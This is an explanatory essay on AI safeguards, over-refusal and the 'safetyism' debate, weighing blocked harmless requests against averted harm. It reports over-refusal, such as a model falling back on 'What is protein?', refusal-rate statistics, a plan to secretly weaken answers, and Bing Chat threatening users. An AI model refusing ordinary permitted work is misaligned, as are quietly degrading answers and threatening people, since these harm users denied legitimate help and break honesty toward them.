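# AI safeguards, lost usefulness and the charge of safetyism

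## What AI safeguards do and what safetyism means

AI safeguards are measures that limit what an AI system will do, or for whom, to prevent harm. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers worry most about these systems helping people with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but everyday safeguards also cover hate speech, sexual content and other people's private data.

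Safeguards also stop some people who mean no harm. Critics who think developers accept this loss of usefulness too readily call the habit "safetyism", a word that comes from an argument about American universities. Defenders answer that nobody can call the loss too great before measuring the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent, and some add that a risk of human extinction changes how the two should be weighed.

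### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training builds the limit into the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. This approach is weak because the model has to infer the user's intent from the wording. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered the dry, engineering-style version in full and refused the blunter one.

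OpenAI has since moved to what it calls safe-completions, beginning with GPT-5. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model learns to give general guidance and leave out the operational detail. This kind of safeguard can make an answer less useful without a visible refusal, so the loss is harder to count.

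Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that check requests and answers and flag those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers used with Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Staff write rules separating allowed biology from blocked biology, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on the examples.

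When a safeguard flags a request, the system can refuse it or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged biology question currently goes to Claude Opus 5 and a flagged request about offensive hacking goes to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. A few requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

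Verified access loosens the safeguards for users who have proved their identity and purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that one such program was expanding to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers can get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's model that refuses less of their work. Anthropic has verification programs for life scientists and security teams.

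Sometimes a developer uses delayed release, giving a model only to a chosen group at first, and everyone else cannot use the model at all until the delay ends. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large jump in its capabilities. It gave the model only to partners in a defensive security program, about 40 organizations according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

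Governments can impose limits too. On June 12, 2026, the United States applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Legal restrictions and delayed releases are not always easy to distinguish. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that OpenAI was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the same time because the government had asked it to.

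### Over-refusal and missed harm

A safeguard can fail in two ways. Over-refusal, a false positive, is declining or weakening an answer to a harmless request. Missed harm, a false negative, is letting a harmful request through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a plain case of over-refusal. In the week Fable 5 launched, the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?"

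That one was a blunder, and Fable 5 soon answered the question normally. Other errors are harder to remove because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help people do good or cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can phrase a request as ordinary research of this kind. The text may then contain nothing to distinguish the attacker from a researcher, so the safeguard can only estimate the probability that the user intends harm.

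A developer turns the probability into a decision by setting a threshold, and the system blocks any request that the classifier scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold blocks every harmful request and allows every harmless one.

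Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and for Fable 5 it made the cybersecurity margin much wider than in any earlier launch. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but lets fewer harmful ones through. It also protects against some jailbreaks, the tricks users find for getting around a safeguard, because a trick that gets only slightly past the blocking threshold reaches material that was probably harmless anyway.

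Training produces the same trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training made two small models block more than 90% of attacks, but also raised their refusal rate for prompts that only looked toxic to more than 20%.

The tradeoff between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones holds for a system at a given level of skill. A system that is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart can make fewer errors of both types. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models whose weights can be downloaded and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata refused four in ten harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A complaint about over-refusal may therefore be about a line drawn in the wrong place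 or a classifier that is not good enough, and moving the line fixes only the first problem.

### When blocking is worth it

Where should the line go? A simple rule from decision theory gives the shape of an answer. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that blocking it averts, and B the benefit that blocking destroys if the request is harmless. Blocking is worth it when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

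The left side is the expected gain from blocking, and the right side is the expected loss. Dividing both sides by p × B gives H / B > (1 − p) / p. The right side is now the number of harmless requests for every harmful one, among requests the system can't tell apart. Blocking is the better choice if preventing one harm is worth more than answering that many harmless requests.

H is only the harm that blocking prevents, so it already accounts for the chance that the person would have failed anyway. It also excludes any harm the person could have done with a textbook, a search engine or a rival's model. The harm that an AI system adds beyond such tools is usually called marginal risk. If the same help is easy to get elsewhere, H is close to zero, no matter how terrible the plan is.

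Suppose that 10 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but not absurd. On average, the classifier would catch 9.9 harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,010 for each harmful request caught. About 99.9% of the requests it flags would be harmless, even though it classifies 99% of each group correctly. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

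By the rule, blocking is worth it here only if H, the harm averted per harmful request, is more than 1,010 times B, the value of the average lost answer. If that answer was worth a dollar to the person who asked, the averted harm has to be worth more than about $1,010. Blocking serious help toward a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meets that threshold, even after a heavy discount for the chance that the attack fails, but blocking help with a prank does not.

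The ratio is very sensitive to the rate of false flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.15% of harmless requests instead of 1%, and still catches 99% of the harmful ones, it blocks about 1,500 harmless requests, and the ratio drops to about 150 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught. That is an 85% cut, the same proportion by which Anthropic says it reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August 2026. Lower rates are possible where the forbidden subject is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to block weapons-related answers, which flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. In the example, a false-flag rate of 0.05% would lower the ratio to about 50.

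Averages can mislead, though, when deciding how wide to make a safety margin. Suppose a developer can set a classifier to one of two thresholds. The strict one wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 99% of harmful ones, as before, while the looser one wrongly flags 0.15% and catches 95%. Moving from the looser threshold to the strict one blocks 8,500 more harmless requests and catches 0.4 more harmful ones, or a little over 21,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught. That is about twenty times the strict threshold's average of 1,010 to one. The strict threshold could still be justified if H is very large, but anyone defending it has to defend the 21,000-to-one ratio rather than the average.

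A fallback lowers B because the user loses only the difference between the stronger model's answer and the weaker one's, instead of the whole answer as in a flat refusal. If the weaker answer is worth 90% as much, B shrinks to a tenth, and at 1,010 to one the averted harm need only exceed 101 times the value of a full answer. The loss is close to nothing for "What is protein?" but may be most of the value for a chemist designing a drug, and Anthropic does not currently recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. A fallback can also lower H a little, since the weaker model may give a malicious user some help, so Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to a model that is less skilled in the subject than Fable 5.

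Verified access helps a developer estimate p, the chance that a request will lead to harm. A question about a software flaw is riskier from an anonymous account than from a vetted security team, and a developer who can tell who is asking can block the anonymous account and answer the team.

### What safetyism means

The word "safetyism" is older than the dispute over AI. Greg Lukianoff, a civil rights lawyer, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made it popular in 2018 with *The Coddling of the American Mind*, their book about universities and raising children. They objected to trigger warnings, to campaigns to keep speakers off campus, and to parents who shield children from every imaginable danger. *The Safety Police*, their article on the same theme, defines safetyism as "a culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value", so people will not trade safety against other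 practical and moral concerns.

Under this definition, people treat safety as a sacred value and so refuse to trade it off against other things. A sacred value is one that people hold to be beyond price. Most parents, for example, would refuse to name a sum of money that would make up for an injury to their child. If safety is beyond price, no amount of learning, freedom or convenience can outweigh it, and Haidt and Lukianoff add that this holds "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

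A person acting from safetyism blocks a request without comparing the two sides of the decision rule, even when p is tiny, H is slight and B is large. Someone who blocks 10,000 harmless requests after estimating that H is enormous has made that comparison. The estimate may be very wrong, but evidence could change it. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, so a count of refusals cannot by itself establish the charge of safetyism.

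Haidt and Lukianoff also made a causal claim, separate from their definition of safetyism. They argued that overprotecting children makes them more fragile, much as keeping children away from peanuts seems to have led to more peanut allergies, and that adults then see a need for more protection. Because this claim is about how young people develop, applying it to chatbot users would require separate evidence.

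The term "safetyism" soon spread beyond the campus. By 2021 Michael Brendan Dougherty, writing for American Compass, was applying it to mask rules, fear of lawsuits and the general timidity of American institutions. In *Against Safetyism*, Hobart and Huber (2023) applied it to people who fear an AI catastrophe.

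## The objection that safeguards waste the benefits of AI

The objection rests on the good that AI could do. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concluded, as quoted by TechRadar, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

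Fortune (2023) asked in response who was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI might also end lives. Some developers do now limit scientific uses. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complaining that the company's new model would hold back people building AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He wrote that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

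Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber, a writer and technology founder, attack the fears behind the caution in their 2023 essay. They discuss scenarios such as the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They think these scenarios rest on doubtful assumptions: that engineers can't build safety measures into such a system, that nobody could contain it, that natural selection would shape it as it shaped animals, and that a superintelligent machine would inevitably turn evil. If these assumptions are wrong, people are giving up benefits to avoid an imaginary danger. But many of the safeguards in today's chatbots don't depend on any of these assumptions. For example, a classifier that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen guards against a malicious person, who would be dangerous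 even if the AI had no goals of its own.

Hobart and Huber's 2024 book *Boom* goes further, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*. They say that AI safetyism has come to dominate Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could hold back progress so much that it would "become an existential risk in itself". They compare it with the opposition to nuclear power and fracking. Solana, the editor who published their essay, was more tentative. He called safetyism "perhaps" more dangerous than anything people fear from AI, and granted that some concern about the technology is justified.

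An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A delay to AI would qualify only if it lasted forever, or if it left people without a tool they needed against some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Opposition to nuclear power may have done great harm, but humanity survived it and can still build reactors. Hobart and Huber could still be right about AI, but they would need to say which catastrophe AI would avert and how likely that is. That would be the same kind of speculative forecast that they distrust in people who fear AI.

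### The invisible graveyard

Critics argue that developers and governments are repeatedly too cautious. Their explanation for this is borrowed from an older argument about drug approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a bad drug or by holding back a good one. When it approves a bad drug, reporters can find some of the victims and write about how the agency failed them. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that people who die for lack of a good drug get no such attention, and he described them as lying in an "invisible graveyard". The public doesn't see these deaths, so officials have little reason to fear blame for them.

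*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives an example from Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA team reviewing recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". According to the article, a bad drug on the market leads to injuries, complaints and legal penalties, which tend to correct the error, but keeping a good drug off the market produces no such signal.

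Officials do sometimes prevent a disaster by saying no. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi blames "safetyism" at the FDA for a public health crisis but begins with Frances Oldham Kelsey, who refused to approve thalidomide in 1960. The drug turned out to cause severe deformities in newborns, and President Kennedy gave her a medal, though an official who approved a good drug a year early would probably not get one.

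Biased incentives don't prove that the FDA's standard is too strict, though. Tabarrok's evidence for that is a study by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo. They used data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from each kind of error for different diseases, and found that how demanding a clinical trial should be depended on what patients stood to lose by waiting. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. The best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills 99% of patients within five years once it reaches stage IV. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, which means the usual standard was too lenient for that disease.

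Some critics apply the graveyard argument directly to AI. *The Enemies of Progress*, published by From the New World, predicts that slowing AI research would cause a "deadly stagnation" that kills hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. It bases this prediction on the history of nuclear power and drug regulation rather than on an estimate for AI.

Warnings about AI can get attention. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) documents extreme rhetoric about AI from 2023 and early 2024. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of posts about the dangers of AI, which had 173 million views within weeks, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Neither example shows that the benefits of AI get less attention than they deserve, but few people are likely to notice a drug discovery that never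 happened.

The argument about blame fits chatbots less well than drugs. A patient may never learn about the drug that would have saved her, but a chatbot user usually knows when a question has been refused and can post a screenshot. An AI company can also lose customers to competitors, which the FDA doesn't have. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the limits visible after an outcry over its plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. The graveyard argument is stronger where users can't see what they are missing, as when a developer holds back a model or a chatbot leaves out something useful without saying so.

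The idea that visible errors correct themselves also doesn't apply to errors that can't be undone. The FDA can take a bad drug off the market, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread.

### Honest users and determined attackers

People who can't get a product often use something else. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok relays the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people waiting for a vaccine close schools, work from home and cancel medical appointments, and nobody has to show that these substitutes are safe and effective. Likewise, a nurse whose question an AI refuses to answer may turn to a worse source, and someone planning an attack may download a model without safeguards.

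Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thinks that restrictions mostly fail to stop people who want to misuse AI. Howard (2023) wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that most people would use powerful models "to create, and to protect", but that determined groups could steal a model through bribery or blackmail, or train their own for about $100 million. City Journal made a similar argument about countries in 2023, saying that no world body could enforce a pause, so humanity would be less safe if the safety debate caused America to lose its lead over rivals.

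Honest users bear most of the burden of safeguards, but attackers are so rare that this would be true even of a worthwhile safeguard. The objection holds only if attackers also get what they want despite the safeguards.

The decision rule can take account of this. Let H now be the full harm that a request could lead to, and B the full value of a harmless answer, before anyone looks elsewhere. Let s be the share of the harm that attackers would still cause with other tools, and t the share of the benefit that honest users would still get from other tools. Blocking is worth it when

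p × (1 − s) × H > (1 − p) × (1 − t) × B.

If s and t are equal and below 100%, the other tools make no difference to the decision. The argument works only if attackers can replace the lost help more easily than honest users can. If s is 90% and t is 50%, for example, the harm at stake must be five times what would justify the same safeguard if nobody had an alternative.

It isn't clear whether attackers or legitimate users find substitutes more easily. An attacker may be willing to use a stolen or untested model, while a hospital or bank may forbid its staff to use one. But a student asking about proteins can use textbooks, while someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may need help that only the strongest models can give. The answer will differ by subject and change as freely available models improve.

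Anthropic has a partial reply. Its documentation for Fable 5 says that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks the terms of service. The company says it added a technical limit as well to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). A technical limit can stop some people who would ignore a written rule, though neither stops someone who switches to another company's model.

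### Who controls access

Howard's larger worry was about power. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models and discussed licensing their development. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A government that insists on such a guarantee, he said, has to deny the public access to the full model and allow only a narrow service like ChatGPT.

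A few companies would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones, which would increase their lead. People who wanted power would try to join these companies or steal from them. Howard feared that the imbalance of power could become severe enough to destroy society.

This argument is in some tension with Howard's claim that controlling the spread of AI is futile because anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it, and volunteers can pool their gaming computers to train new ones. If that is right, a few companies couldn't keep the technology to themselves for long. Howard seems to answer that the rich and the ruthless would get access while law-abiding people went without. This is plausible, but the danger would then depend on how long that gap in access lasted.

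The worry has grown since. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) accuses would-be regulators, including AI industry leaders, of trying to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". It adds that banning uncontrolled research would deprive the public of tools to defend itself against harmful AI.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of who may develop it. He suggests holding people liable for harmful uses, making them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing places such as chemical laboratories. Adam Thierer, a technology researcher at the R Street Institute, argues for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to create things without asking for approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the "mother, may I" approach. *The high price of regulating AI*, also from the institute,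 summarizes his view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

One argument for this rule is that people learn from mistakes. Truth on the Market's *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly* (2023) quotes Wildavsky's remark that trial and error is better than "trial without error", and counts the COVID vaccines as a success for trial and error. But it also says that large clinical trials are the surest way to learn whether a drug is safe.

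Thierer's rule alone doesn't settle much about chatbots, because people disagree about whether AI help with a pathogen is a concrete, near-term threat. It is also mainly a rule for governments, whereas a company that declines to answer a question is making its own choice about what to sell. Still, a biologist who has to prove her identity and purpose before the company will help her may not care much whether a company or a government imposed the requirement.

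### Three charges in one word

People who complain of safetyism may mean that developers refuse to give up any safety for other benefits, that they give up too much usefulness for the safety they gain, or that they use safety as a pretext for control. These charges need different evidence and are hard to reconcile. For example, a company that uses safety as a pretext for control doesn't put safety above everything else.

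The charge that developers never trade safety for other goods is closest to Haidt and Lukianoff's definition of safetyism. A critic making it would have to show that developers treat trivial and serious dangers alike, or that they keep a safeguard whatever they learn about its drawbacks. Anthropic's behavior doesn't fit this well. When it apologized for the hidden limits on Fable 5, it said "We made the wrong tradeoff", so it at least accepted that there was a tradeoff to make.

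Some critics make the charge against the effective altruism movement instead of a company. The movement tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on AI safety. One member, a founder of the AI startup Mechanize, wrote that slowing AI appeared to have become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other values. He offered a little evidence, saying that a prominent member had called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting the company, but one insult can't show much about a whole movement. Other members replied that his accuser didn't speak for them, and some thought the quarrel was really about his earlier work for an organization with safety-minded funders.

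*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published by Mechanize, criticizes the AI safety community for having no standard argument that critics can answer. That must be frustrating for critics, but a community can have many arguments and still be willing to give them up.

Others accuse the same movement of caring too little about extinction. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to the AI industry and too willing to let machines take over from people. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. This is an accusation, not a survey finding, but it is a strange one to make against people who supposedly would never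 trade safety for anything else. Reason reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade. He still works there, which is a tradeoff even if he believes he can lower the risk from inside.

Critics who say developers trade usefulness for safety at the wrong rate are harder to dismiss, because they accept that developers make tradeoffs and dispute only whether those tradeoffs are good. To support this charge, they need to estimate how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks, what the answers would have been worth, and how much harm the safeguard prevents after allowing for other tools. They should estimate these for the last increase in strictness as well as for the safeguard on average. Montazerhodjat and Lo's study is a good model, finding the usual standard too strict for one cancer and too lenient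 for another. A comparable study of AI might well find the same contrast between biology and cybersecurity, or between two subjects within biology. The history of nuclear power can make over-caution plausible, but developers can't use it to set a classifier's threshold.

The charge that safety is a pretext is about motives, so useful evidence would include internal documents, or restrictions that follow a company's commercial interests more closely than they follow the danger. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* draws this kind of distinction. It calls the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but intellectually consistent, and objects to the limits on AI development work. Those limits also make it harder for competitors to use Claude against Anthropic. Anthropic says it set them because it worries about speeding up AI development, and both motives could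 be real.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the company also restrains itself. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) finds no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own model development, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. This is consistent with a pretext, but also with a race in which every company wants to slow down and none wants to go first. Amodei's proposal is for companies to coordinate.

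In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that warnings of extinction are a corporate plot. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also points out that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that any particular restriction is necessary, because people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them.

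The critics also have interests. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and traced much of the campaign to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though some of the heaviest posters had no known ties. A financial interest on either side is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Toner's and Crawford's replies

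Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that "safetyist" is the wrong label. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she says that safetyists want to remove every risk no matter what is lost, whereas people in AI safety like to think in expected values, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability, and are fond of bets with a small chance of a huge benefit.

Toner finds a better criticism in Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner thinks some policies popular in AI safety are stasist, though she doesn't consider AI safety stasist by nature. Her examples include licensing the developers of advanced models, keeping dangerous technology in few hands, and assuming that having only one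 or two leading AI projects would be safer. She is especially critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom imagines inventions as balls in an urn, where a single black ball would destroy civilization, and concludes that protecting against such inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance.

Toner's point about expected values is a fairly good but incomplete answer to the charge that safety is never traded for other benefits. If the possible loss is large enough, an expected-value calculation can rule out a risk almost as firmly as a taboo would. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and it would take very many useful answers to outweigh that. Still, unlike someone protecting a sacred value, someone who calculates this way should change course if the probability turns out to be far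 lower.

Expected-value reasoning doesn't answer the charge that developers give up too much usefulness for the safety they gain. People can do the arithmetic correctly but start with a bad estimate of the danger, or forget to count the benefits they are giving up. Toner seems to agree with the critics about this. In a footnote, she complains that much AI safety thinking focuses too narrowly on solutions to black-ball problems, apparently without regard for how bad those solutions would be if there were no black balls.

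It also doesn't answer the charge that safety is a pretext for control, since people who want control can do the same calculation. But Toner's contrast between dynamism and stasis lets critics object to control without proving bad motives. A licensing board of honest, frightened people would still force newcomers to ask permission. Critics can judge the rules themselves, and one of Postrel's tests is whether rules protect criticism, competition and feedback. Limits on using Claude for AI development do badly on this test. Visible refusals do better than hidden ones because users can complain about them.

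Toner also applies the contrast to AI itself. She argues that a world in which people are dead or powerless isn't dynamic, however inventive its machines are, so preventing catastrophe comes first. But she says that preventing it by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. Her suggestions are modest: more transparency, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and open models, with some precautions before releasing the most advanced ones.

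Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, shares the critics' enthusiasm for technology but thinks they are wrong to treat safety as opposed to progress. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published there, he argues that safety is one of progress's achievements. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. Engineers and doctors learned from such disasters, and people gradually came to expect products to be tested before sale. He calls his approach solutionism, which means admitting a technology's risks and then working to solve them so that development can continue.

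Crawford agrees with much of what the critics say. He says that concern for safety has become an obsession that has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. He also warns that people who sincerely fear a technology can form coalitions with people who want to keep out competitors, so the same safeguard can have both sincere and self-serving supporters. He concludes that society should reform its safety culture without abolishing it.

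Both sides cite nuclear power. Hobart and Huber use it as a warning against excessive fear. Crawford largely agrees with them, but The Roots of Progress also praises containment units and other nuclear safety engineering. The two lessons are compatible, because a containment unit makes a running reactor safer, while refusing a permit prevents the reactor from being built.

Crawford's comparison with seat belts works the same way. A driver wearing a seat belt can still go anywhere, but when a chatbot refuses a question, the user doesn't get the answer. The comparison is much better suited to a classifier that learns to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker than to one that blocks both.

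## The reply that harms must be measured first

Anyone who says that a safeguard sacrifices too much usefulness is comparing that loss with the harm the safeguard prevents. Defenders of safeguards reply that critics usually know only the loss. Blocked users complain and developers can count refusals, but nobody has a good count of the attacks that were prevented. The defenders argue that the critics' claim has no support if the harm is unknown, so people should measure the harm first.

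Someone who has no idea of p, the chance that a request is harmful, or H, the harm that blocking it averts, can't say which side of the decision rule is larger. But the rule doesn't need exact figures. In the earlier example, where each lost answer was worth a dollar, we only need to know whether the averted harm is above or below $1,010. If every plausible estimate lies between $5 and $200, the safeguard costs too much, even without a precise measurement. If the estimates run from $50 to $5 million, they fall on both sides of $1,010, and the defenders have a point.

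### Who has to prove it

If nobody knows the harm, defenders cannot say that the safeguard is worth the lost usefulness either. Some critics conclude that developers and governments should restrict nothing until someone has shown harm, while some defenders conclude that they should loosen nothing until someone has ruled it out. Both sides accept that the harm is unknown and disagree about what to do in the meantime, so they are arguing about who carries the burden of proof. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", since each side tries to make its own view the default until somebody refutes it.

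Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected examples of critics placing the burden of proof on those who want rules. When California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI. Seventeen researchers took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

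Casper and colleagues answer that setting the standard of evidence too high can keep people from ever meeting it, because companies hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A rule requiring such reports would produce evidence, so it makes little sense to reject the rule for lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues also recall that a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy argued the same way in 1990.

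The historical examples are less helpful than the point about Bing Chat. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so Congress had evidence and was being told to ignore it. Picking only cases where the danger was real also makes waiting look like a mistake, whereas a list of false alarms would support the opposite default.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue on political grounds that those who want restrictions should have to justify them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a later piece for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say an intervention needs a stronger justification if it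 acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

A company's own classifier acts on anticipated harm, and most of the people it burdens would have caused no harm. But it doesn't use the power of the state, so the argument from liberty is much stronger against a licensing law than against a refusal by Claude.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the European Union leans toward precaution, while the United States prefers to regulate after a harm or market failure is known. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research by about 100 experts, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, policymakers can act early on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for better evidence and perhaps intervene too late.

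### The marginal-risk framework

If both sides agree to measure harms, they still need to agree on what to measure. A widely used answer is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step procedure for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They tried it on automated vulnerability detection, the use of AI to search software for security flaws.

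1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they would use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to worry about all of them.
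3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model, although sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models, have better access to their own systems, and had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer.
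6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, will invest in using them, and won't see the balance shift dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images with Photoshop for years, but open models let someone without any skill make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and the researchers saw no easy defense. Using this procedure can therefore lead to conclusions against AI as well as in its favor.

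The verdict on vulnerability detection dates from February 2024, and its assumptions now look less secure. One sign is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan still stress that fuzzers had searched for flaws on a superhuman scale for years without extraordinary restrictions. But they now accept that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Measurements of marginal risk go out of date as models improve, so they need to be repeated.

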